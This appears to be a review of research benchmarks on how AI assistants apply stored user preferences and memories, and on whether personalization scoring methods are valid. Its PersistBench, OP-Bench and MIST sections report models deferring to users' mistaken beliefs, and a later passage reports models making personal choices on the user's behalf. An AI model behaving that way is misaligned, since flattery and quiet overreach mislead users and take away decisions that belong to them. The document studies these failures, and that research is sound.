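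The unsuitable preferences also made some messages less effective. On a five-point scale, an LLM judge rated Gemini 3 Pro's messages 4.86 for completing the task without preferences in memory and 3.75 with them. GPT-5.2's messages scored about 4.9 in both cases.

### How strong the trade-off is

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models that apply more of the suitable preferences also apply more of the unsuitable ones. The two rates correlate at about 0.49 across the ten models, but this depends almost entirely on Mistral 7B, a small model that applied few preferences of any kind. Without it, the correlation drops to about 0.07. Six of the models apply suitable preferences at nearly the same rate, between 86% and 89%, but their misapplication rates range from 41% to 86%, so a model can evidently apply most suitable preferences without misapplying others as often as the worst of these models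 do.

Comparisons within a single model give better evidence of a trade-off. Yoon and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 235B and K-EXAONE with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised both rates in each model. In many reasoning traces, the model treated the preferences as a checklist, ticking off the sarcasm, the newsletter format and the nickname.

They also tried a prompt that told models to include only preferences appropriate to the task and suppress any that would violate its norms.

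| Model | Misapplication, default prompt | Misapplication, selective prompt | Change in appropriate application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | −3.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | −3.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | −0.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | −2.8 points |

Yoon and colleagues say the prompt does not solve the problem, and a letter to an immigration officer with one unsuitable flourish in eight is still a bad letter. But the prompt has a large effect on two of the four models and reduces adherence only slightly. Gemini 3 Pro went from the worst of the four to the best. Apparently it could already identify the unsuitable preferences but did not act on this without the prompt. With the selective prompt, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B misapplied fewer preferences than the ordinary version and applied more of the suitable ones,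 a reversal of the effect reasoning had without it.

The default prompt probably explains some of this. It follows a template that OpenAI used in September 2025, and it tells the model that the memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". A model that takes this literally will use all of them. The default scores therefore partly measure how each model interprets that one sentence, though the sentence does come from a real product.

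All the models that Yoon and colleagues compared by type of preference had trouble suppressing nicknames and markers such as emojis. GPT-5.2 did much better with roles and formats. Perhaps a single misplaced emoji is harder for a model to detect than a whole letter written absurdly in the style of a school newsletter.

### PERG: correct answers lost to a preference

In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether user preferences make models less accurate. Their benchmark, PERG, contains about 7,200 multiple-choice questions from three existing tests of academic knowledge, common sense and popular misconceptions. Each question comes with a preference about presentation, such as a wish for background information or plain language, which should change the explanation but not the answer.

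One question is how many times a cat can die. With no user preference, a model correctly answered that a cat can die only once. When the user preferred context and background information, the model chose "A cat has nine lives" and explained the saying at length.

The main measure is the breakage rate, the share of questions that a model answered correctly without the preference but incorrectly with it. GPT-4.1 lost 5.0% of its correct answers and Mistral 7B lost 26.3%. The breakage rate leaves out questions that changed from wrong to right. Okite and colleagues don't report these directly, but they do publish a second measure, performance variation, which is the share of questions answered correctly under only one of the two conditions, out of all those answered correctly under at least one. If *b* is the breakage rate and *v* the performance variation, the number of newly correct answers,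 as a share of the originally correct ones, is

(1 − *b*) / (1 − *v*) − 1

The last column of the table uses this formula.

| Model | Correct answers lost | Answers gained (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 16.8% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.8% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.3% | 12.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 17.3% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.4% | 13.4% |
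| Qwen3 32B | 19.6% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.0% | 3.8% |

Larger models lost fewer correct answers in the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Qwen3 was an exception, but with its reasoning mode on, the 32B model lost fewer (10.6%) than the 8B model (18.4%).

For both Llama models, the gains almost cancel out the losses, so the preference made individual answers unstable but hardly affected overall accuracy. Mistral 7B lost about twice as many correct answers as it gained, so its overall accuracy fell.

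It is also unclear how much of the instability comes from personalization. Okite and colleagues repeated the test with five preferences irrelevant to the questions, such as a liking for vegan skincare. Llama 3 70B then lost 5.5% of its correct answers, almost the same as with a relevant preference, and Gemma 2 9B lost 13.3%, somewhat more than with a relevant one. Any extra text in the prompt might have a similar effect. A sentence that expresses no preference, like the one about the email inbox in HorizonBench, would have been a useful control.

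Irrelevant preferences did clearly make models less likely to follow a relevant one when Okite and colleagues mixed the two. Llama 3 70B failed to follow the relevant preference in 15.9% of cases, up from 4.4%, and Mistral 7B in 34.1%, up from 12.4%.

Step-by-step reasoning, worked examples and self-criticism gave mixed results. With worked examples, for instance, Mistral 7B lost fewer correct answers (20.9%) but ignored the preference in 33.8% of cases. Pref-Aligner worked better for most models. In this method, the model answers the question without seeing the preference, then a second copy edits the answer to suit the user. This reduced the share of correct answers lost from 5.6% to 1.1% for Llama 3 70B and from 10.8% to 3.7% for Gemma 2 9B.

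For Qwen3 8B, Pref-Aligner cut the loss of correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%, but the share of cases in which the model ignored the preference rose from 7.2% to 26.1%. Much of the accuracy gain may come from leaving the first answer unchanged. Mistral 7B lost more correct answers with Pref-Aligner (30.9%) than without it, so the method seems to need a model that can edit text without introducing errors.

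### CURATe: facts that should outweigh other people's wishes

Selectivity also means recognizing when a fact about the user must take priority. *CURATe* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with severe allergies, severe phobias, physical constraints and trauma triggers. In an early trial, the researchers told several chatbots that the user's father had died the day before, asked two unrelated questions, and then asked what to do for Father's Day. All but one suggested gifts or activities for "your dad" without mentioning the death.

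The finished benchmark has 337 cases, each in five versions. The user states the critical fact at the start, along with three harmless ones, and asks some trivia questions. The user then asks for advice about an activity that the critical fact makes dangerous. In three of the versions, one, two or three other people would love to do the activity. A user with a peanut allergy might have a partner who loves Pad Thai. To pass, the model has to mention the danger and take it into account, but it doesn't have to advise against the activity.

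The ten models are from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. On average, they passed 75.1% of cases when nobody else was involved, about 53% with one other person who wanted the activity, 46.6% with two and 43.2% with three. Llama 3.1 405B, the best model overall, fell from 99.5% to 78.4%. The drop was much smaller when the three other people had unrelated tastes, so most of it came from the conflict and not the additional text.

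Alberts and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward the desires of the many over the safety of one. The wording of the requests may also have contributed, since they describe the activity as a thrilling or rare opportunity and some add that it would mean a lot to the other person. With neutral wording and two other people, the average for six models rose from 47.8% to 55.3%. A request to be "helpful and harmless" raised it only to 51.5%, but a reminder to consider the user's personal risks and constraints raised it to 94.6%. As in PrefEval, the models had the necessary information but mostly failed to use it without a reminder.

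A model tuned only to BenchPreS could become worse at this task, because it might learn to ignore personal information by default. Conversely, CURATe has no cases where the critical fact is irrelevant, so a model that mentioned the peanut allergy in every answer would pass.

### Memories that encourage agreement

PRISM-X found more flattery in models tuned on people's ratings. Stored memories can also make a model too agreeable, even without additional training, because they reveal what the user believes.

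*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 items, each with a question and a list of memories. In 200 items, the memories come from an unrelated part of the user's life and should not affect the answer. In another 200, they contain a belief or self-image that the model might endorse even though the question calls for an objective answer. The other 100 are a control in which the model needs the memories to answer well. The table shows failure rates, so lower is better.

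| Model | Lets irrelevant memories intrude | Defers to the user's beliefs | Fails to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 91.0% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Median of 18 models | 53.0% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

Two features of the design raise the rates in the first two columns. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program that varied the memories and questions to find combinations that made models fail, and they kept the most effective ones. They also gave each model three attempts at these items and counted an item as failed if any of the answers was bad. A rate of 53% therefore means that between 22% and 53% of individual answers were bad, depending on how the failures were spread across items. For a rate of 97.8%, the range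 is 72% to 98%. Even at the low ends of these ranges, models often deferred to stored beliefs on these items, but the figures don't measure how often they do so in ordinary conversations.

The memories seem to cause these failures. When Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped memories between items, intrusions became 2 to 12 times rarer, and removing the memories substantially reduced deference.

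The control items show that models can use memory well without misusing it. Claude Opus 4.5 almost always used helpful memories and was still among the better models at ignoring irrelevant ones. Across all the models, the correlation between the two failure rates was only −0.38. However, a crude filter that passed on only memories very similar to the question did create a severe trade-off. It cut average intrusions from 50% to zero and deference from 88% to 14%, but raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%.

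*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without memory on 1,700 items testing for irrelevant personal remarks, repetition and excessive agreement. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%, depending on the model and memory system. Part of that drop is inevitable, because a model that knows nothing about the user can't bring up irrelevant personal details.

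The items on factual errors are more informative, because a model can correct a false claim without any memory of the user. GPT-4o mini's score for resisting the error on these items fell from 81.0 without memory to 38.6 when it retrieved earlier conversations. Hu and colleagues also found that memory systems kept returning entries when none was relevant, so the model had to filter them out.

Condensing conversations into memories may make models more likely to defer to a user's misconceptions. *MIST*, the benchmark introduced in *Recalling Too Well* (2026), has users express misconceptions in conversation and later tests whether the model gives the correct answer. Models with memory systems deferred to the misconception more than models that read the original conversations, and the step that extracts memories accounted for much of the increase. This may be because a short note records what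 the user believes but omits the doubts and corrections around it.

### Who decides when a preference applies

All these tests depend on someone's view of what is appropriate, and the teams could not ask the users, who are imaginary. The table shows what each team had to decide and how it checked its decisions.

| Benchmark | What the team had to decide | How it checked |
|---|---|---|
| BenchPreS | Which preferences suit a formal message | Three of the paper's authors labeled the cases independently and kept only unanimous labels |
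| PERG | Which preferences are relevant to a question without changing its answer | One author reviewed the generated preferences; the correct answers come from existing tests |
| CURATe | Which activities are dangerous for the user | The team edited cases by hand to keep only clear dangers; two authors checked the LLM judge, agreeing with it on 49 and 51 of 51 clear ratings |
| PersistBench | Which memories should not affect an answer | Annotators, including the authors, reviewed every item; six annotators also compared answers from eight models, and their ranking closely matched the automatic one |
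| OP-Bench | When an answer should not be personal | Two annotators reviewed each item, and a senior annotator settled disagreements |

PERG depends least on its authors' judgment, and BenchPreS depends on it most. In PERG, the correct answer to a factual question, such as how many times a cat can die, doesn't change with the user's preferences. BenchPreS relies on three annotators, who agreed on 94.3% of the candidate preferences, but all three co-wrote the paper and knew what the benchmark was for. Still, few outsiders would think a comedian's voice suits a letter to an immigration officer.

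Yoon and colleagues kept 39 of 49 candidate contexts and removed most of the harder cases. For example, they dropped a message to a former partner about shared responsibilities, where a joke could help or hurt depending on the relationship. The high misapplication rates are more worrying because they come from obvious cases.

Even some of the obvious cases are ambiguous. A user who wants "to be called Rambo" has told the assistant how to address him, not how to sign a letter to his insurance agent. A model that signs it "Rambo" may have misunderstood whom the preference concerns, rather than misjudged how formal the letter should be. Some suitable preferences are ambiguous too. A user who likes bold type in chat may not want it in letters, yet a model that leaves it out loses credit.

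*PersEvalBench* (2026) describes a user with severe social anxiety who needs private one-on-one sessions and has once mentioned that she prefers female practitioners "if possible". She now urgently needs a dermatologist, and the benchmark counts it as an error if the assistant makes the doctor's sex its main criterion. That seems sensible, but only she can say how many extra days she would wait to see a female doctor. In PersonaMem-v3, Jiang and colleagues also penalize recommendations that repeatedly draw on the same taste, although people surely differ in how soon they tire of a favorite subject.

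Yoon and colleagues accept that asking the user would help in conversation, but point out that it doesn't suit agents that send messages without supervision. A user who sees a draft first can easily delete an emoji, but other effects of a stored preference are much harder to notice. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models on questions that involve a personal choice, which an assistant should leave to the user. Models made the choice themselves in 0% to 3% of answers when their memories were neutral, but in 3% to 38%, depending on the model, when they had a stored preference for short answers. A user who had asked for brevity, perhaps months earlier, would have no way of knowing that this was why the assistant had stopped offering a choice.

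## Studies that check the scoring methods

Most results so far depend on word overlap, LLM judges or reward models. If these don't measure how well an answer fits a particular person, a benchmark can rank models consistently without measuring personalization. Several recent studies therefore test the scoring methods instead of the models, usually on cases where the right result is known, such as two texts by the same author.

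### Three measures of an author's style

Sawant (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, compared three ways to measure whether a model's text resembles a particular person's writing. Qwen 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, imitated 50 bloggers using four prompting methods. One gave the model only a neutral summary of a real post's content. The others added five of the blogger's posts, a description of the blogger's style, or the blogger's posts alongside contrasting posts by other people. The model wrote five texts per blogger with each method, for a total of 1,000.

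The three measures work as follows:

- LUAR is a neural network that learned to recognize authors from millions of Reddit posts. It converts texts into embeddings, and the score is the similarity between the generated posts and the blogger's real ones.
- Trait matching uses an LLM judge, which reads the blogger's posts, writes five yes-or-no questions about their style, and counts how many the new text satisfies.
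- Function-word similarity compares how often two texts use 60 common words such as "the" and "of".

Sawant also scored real posts by the same blogger and by other bloggers. A sound measure should give the same blogger's posts clearly higher scores.

| Measure | Blogger's own posts | Other bloggers' posts | Model without personalization | Best personalized method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 0.756 | 0.626 | 0.484 | 0.508 |
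| Trait matching | 0.427 | 0.390 | 0.384 | 0.542 |
| Function words | 0.742 | 0.695 | 0.741 | 0.761 |

LUAR passes this test. It scored same-author pairs higher than different-author pairs 96% of the time when comparing sets of five posts, and 76% of the time when comparing single posts.

Function-word similarity barely separates the blogger's own posts from text by a model given no information about the blogger. Trait matching is even less reliable, since text written from a style description satisfies more of the traits than the blogger's own posts do. Sawant attributes this to circularity. One language model extracts noticeable features for the description and another extracts noticeable features for the questions, so the text is optimized for what the judge will check. The questions also vary between runs. When the judge extracted traits for the same blogger again, the overlap between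 the lists averaged only 0.22, where 1 means identical lists.

The three measures hardly agree, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07 across the 1,000 texts. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since LUAR is much less reliable on one text than on five. But the choice of measure also changes the conclusion. The style description clearly scores best on trait matching, while all four methods score within 0.024 of one another on LUAR.

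The personalized texts score far below the bloggers' own writing on LUAR. The best method makes up about 9% of the difference between the unpersonalized score and the blogger's own. All four methods score below posts by other bloggers, which Sawant calls the "authorship gap". A smaller test with another model, GLM-4, gave scores of 0.417 to 0.576, also below the 0.626 for other bloggers.

It is less clear that a reader would notice this gap. LUAR was trained on human writing, and a trait common to all machine text might lower every score. Sawant replies that when LUAR compares generated texts with one another, it can identify which blogger a text is meant to imitate (92% on the same kind of test). LUAR therefore detects more than machine origin, but a shared machine style could still lower all the scores by a similar amount without removing the differences between bloggers. The figure fell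 to 63% when LUAR compared generated texts with real posts, the comparison the benchmark depends on.

In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), the accuracy of style embeddings was 38.3% lower on text written by models than in the easiest of the study's three settings. The drop was 26.7% for measures based on word sequences and 11.3% for LLM judges. Sawant's study is good evidence against the two weaker measures, but it had no human readers, so it doesn't establish that LUAR tracks what people perceive.

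In *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, Jangra and de Wynter (2026) compared 32 measures with human ratings in ten languages. Models rewrote texts in the style of a sample, and three annotators rated each result. Style was the hardest quality to score. The judgments of Gemma 4 31B, an open model, had a correlation of 0.38 with the style ratings, compared with 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.07 for GPT-5.5. All three did far better (0.73 to 0.76) at detecting content that had leaked from the style sample into the rewrite. The annotators agreed well with one another about style, so its subjectivity doesn't fully explain the judges' poor results.

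A measure with a low average correlation can still contain useful information. One embedding measure tracked style in most languages but correlated with it in the opposite direction in Frisian and Japanese, so its average correlation was close to zero. After Jangra and de Wynter calibrated every measure to human ratings in each language, the simplest measures matched the strongest judges on style, and a combination of all the measures did almost twice as well as the best single measure. However, calibration requires the human ratings that automatic measures are supposed to replace.

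### An LLM judge against ROUGE

Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, studied a different use of scoring, in which a small model writes 30 candidate answers for a user and a second model tries to pick the best one. On LaMP's headline task, always picking the candidate with the highest ROUGE score would raise the average score from 0.129 for a single attempt to 0.230. Achieving that gain in practice depends on whether a realistic judge can find those candidates.

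Zhang and He gave a strong general-purpose language model the user's history and had it score each headline from 1 to 10. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.099 with ROUGE scores. Zhang and He conclude that general-purpose models can't capture a user's style from a limited history.

The low correlation alone doesn't support this, because it would be just as low if ROUGE were the faulty measure. In the earlier example about bus fares, ROUGE scored a false headline above a good one, so a judge that ranked the two correctly would disagree with it. A judge that ignored the journalist and picked the catchiest line would also disagree with it. Both measures could also be poor in different ways. To find out how good each measure is, someone would have to ask the journalists which of the 30 headlines they would use.

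A second result is more direct evidence against the judge because it doesn't involve word overlap. The judge ranked the journalist's actual headline 12.7th out of 30 on average, compared with 15.5 for random ordering. But it placed that headline in the top five 34.7% of the time, about twice as often as chance. The journalist might also have preferred some of the model's headlines to the original, in which case the judge would have been right to rank them higher.

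Zhang and He's other evidence has the same weakness. When a small model, Qwen3-4B, compared the candidates in pairs, its choices matched ROUGE's 49.9% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A reward model trained for each user did best, with a ROUGE score of 0.179, but its training data were ROUGE scores. They also confirmed the ranking of methods with a measure of similarity in meaning, but it too compares each candidate with the one headline the journalist wrote. It is also unclear whether the judge's picks score higher on ROUGE than random ones, because its picks scored 0.144 and the paper gives random selection 0.134 in one part and 0.155 in another.

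### Judges that take the user's point of view

Other researchers give the judge a description of the user instead of old texts. PREF, by Fu and colleagues, has three steps:

1. A language model lists what any good answer to the question should contain, without considering the user.
2. It reorders the list to suit the user's preference and adds whatever is missing. If someone who dislikes fish asks for a Japanese dish, the new list might include avoiding fish.
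3. It scores each answer against the new list.

With GPT-4.1 mini, the lists averaged about ten general points and fewer than one addition. A quarter of the additions were things to avoid, which there is no reason to include in a general list.

On 200 of PrefEval's implicit multiple-choice questions, PREF gave the correct option the highest score 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. The correct options come from PrefEval's labels for imaginary users, not from ratings by real users, although Fu and colleagues describe the result as close alignment with human judgments. PREF also receives the preference as a separate input, while the models in the reminder test probably had to pick it out of a conversation. For Llama 3 70B, leaving out the second step made practically no difference to accuracy, presumably because the model still saw the preference when it scored the answers.

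A judge that has the preference in writing can check whether an answer complies with it, but not how strongly the user feels, which exceptions they would accept or whether they have changed their mind. For a user who dislikes jazz, it would mark down an answer recommending a New Orleans restaurant with a jazz trio, even if the user would gladly put up with the music for the food.

A short profile tells a judge less. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave language models a description of a real person and had them predict which of two answers that person had preferred. These are GPT-4's results, with 50% as chance:

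| Data | What GPT-4 had to predict | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Which text fits a person's stated attributes | 94.6% |
| PRISM | Which reply the participant preferred | 72.8% |
| OpinionQA | The respondent's answer to a survey question | 63.5% |
| Empathic Conversations | The person's reaction to a distressing news story | 59.1% |

Dong and colleagues point out that the Reddit score is high because the right option more or less restates the profile. In the other tasks, the judge has to infer a preference from facts such as age, education and religion, which is often impossible. In their example, knowing that someone is a doctor reveals little about what that person likes to drink.

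On PRISM, the judge was right 72.8% of the time with the full profile and about 72.7% of the time when it knew only the participant's religion, a figure calculated from the published counts. Dong and colleagues explain that one reply was often so much better that anyone would have preferred it. The score therefore mostly measures general quality. On OpinionQA, where no option is better written than another, cutting the profile down to religion lowered accuracy from about 63% to 59%.

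GPT-4, the judge, also rated its own certainty. When it gave a rating of at least 80%, it was right in 91% of the PRISM cases and 80% of the OpinionQA cases. Only 12% of all PRISM cases and 16% of all OpinionQA cases met that threshold, so a benchmark that kept only those would leave out most users' preferences, and probably the more unusual ones.

Human annotators given the same kind of profile were about as accurate as GPT-4. On 300 OpinionQA cases, the majority vote of three annotators matched the respondent's answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. This can be a reason to accept an LLM judge in place of human annotators, but it is also a reason to doubt annotators who are not the user, since the annotators and GPT-4 were both wrong more than a third of the time.

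Newer models have similar trouble. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them as judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 800 pairs of answers from a Chinese assistant's logs, where the user's behavior indicated which answer they preferred. Without a profile of the user, the judges picked the preferred answer 55% to 65% of the time. Adding a profile of seven broad facts, such as age group, region, education and how expensive the user's device is, raised accuracy by an average of about 11 points on pairs that differed in style. It had almost no effect on pairs that depended on the user's current situation or underlying need. That seems right, since someone's age and education may suggest how technical an explanation should be but not what they need today.

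Hong and colleagues also trained a judge on users' past choices. It predicted 76.9% of choices correctly without the user's profile and 81.9% with it. They compare this with 82.7% for human annotators, who apparently saw only the conversation and the two answers. If people can predict more than four in five choices without a profile, most of these choices reflect what people generally like, and only the rest can test personalization.

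### Choosing an answer and writing one

Many benchmarks use multiple choice instead of a judge, which introduces a different error. As PrefEval's two versions showed, recognizing the reply that suits a user is usually easier than writing one unprompted, because the options hint at what matters.

Guessing also inflates multiple-choice scores. If a model knows the answer to a share *s* of the questions and guesses among *k* options on the rest, its accuracy *p* will be *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*, so

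*s* = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

By this formula, the two Claude 3 models that scored 46% to 53% on PrefEval's long conversations answered roughly 28% to 37% of the questions correctly without guessing. That is still far above their rate of about 8% in free answers. A multiple-choice score is therefore best treated as a rough upper limit on what the model would do unprompted.

Recognizing a good response can be harder than writing one. In Zhang and He's experiment, the small model's 30 attempts often included a headline close to the journalist's, at least by ROUGE, but the judges couldn't pick it out. Multiple choice is easy when the options differ in one obvious respect that the user has talked about. When they differ in tone or phrasing, a model may produce a good fit by chance without being able to recognize it.

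### Checks for a reported score

A personalization score means little unless it is compared with the score of a model that has no information about the user. *BehaviorBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict real users' decisions from records of their behavior, includes this baseline and finds that the records consistently improve predictions. It also finds that the ranking of models depends on the metric, so a good result on one metric is weak evidence that a model is better than the others.

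The baseline has to be fair. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) used an older LaMP task in which a model sorts news articles into 15 categories. A trained add-on compressed six of the user's earlier articles into a form that a small Qwen model could use. The researchers then replaced or removed that history in several ways.

| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
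| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other people's articles, matched for category and content | 78.4% |
| None, in training or testing | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None in testing, but present in training | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

The history appears to add 4.8 points when the baseline is a model that learned to rely on it and then had it deleted, but it adds 2.3 points when the baseline is a model trained to work without it.

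Beating even a fair baseline doesn't show that a model has learned the user's tastes. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) demonstrates this with ratings. Suppose a generous customer gives 4.5 stars to products she likes and 3.5 to the rest. A program without her history predicts 3 for everything and is off by 1 star on average. A program that uses only her average rating predicts 4 for everything and is off by half a star, even though it can't distinguish the products she likes from the rest. As a control, the paper shuffles her past ratings among the products. If the predictions stay just as good, the program wasn't using her opinion of any particular product.

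The more common control substitutes another user's history, and the result depends heavily on which user is chosen. In Romanova and colleagues' table, a random user's history lowers the score by 10.1 points. Most of that drop comes from the change in subject matter, though it could be mistaken for strong personalization. The category labels alone, without any article text, reproduced 86% of the gap, and matching the articles for category and content shrank it to 0.9 points. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' control, matched strangers' records did nearly as well as the user's own.

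Romanova and colleagues also compared users who were in the model's training data with users who weren't. A user's own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points for users in the training data and by 0.65 points for the others, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2. The model may therefore have partly memorized its training users. On four other LaMP tasks, they found no clear difference between a user's own history and a random one. The model was small and was given only six past articles, so a larger one with more history might do better.

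Hong and colleagues applied the same control to a judge. When the judge saw the user's profile, its preference for unpersonalized answers dropped from 62.5% to 54.8%. With a scrambled profile, more than two fifths of that drop remained. Part of the shift toward personalized answers therefore came from giving the judge any profile, whether or not it was the right one.

The value of human agreement with a scoring method depends on who agreed and on what. The best evidence is the target user's own verdict. Annotators can reliably check whether a reply contains a jazz club, but the OpinionQA test shows that they guess opinions from a profile poorly. Some checks involve no people. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) had other language models vote on whether its judge had followed its instructions, but a judge could follow them perfectly and still disagree with every user. Agreement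 also has to hold for individuals, because simulated raters can match the average while getting most people wrong. It should be compared with a realistic maximum, since people don't fully agree even with themselves.

Benchmarks should score fit to the user separately from general quality. Jangra and de Wynter had annotators rate style, factual accuracy, leakage and usability separately, so when a rewrite captured the style but invented facts, a high style score couldn't offset a low accuracy score. PREF measures both fit to the user and general quality but combines them into one score.

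In a separate comparison, Hong and colleagues found that their judge slightly more often preferred answers written without the user's profile, even when the judge was given that profile. Six of the seven assistants wrote shorter answers when they received a profile, and the more an assistant shortened its answers, the more often they lost. GPT-5.5 kept its answers at about the same length and was the only assistant whose personalized answers won in every group of users.
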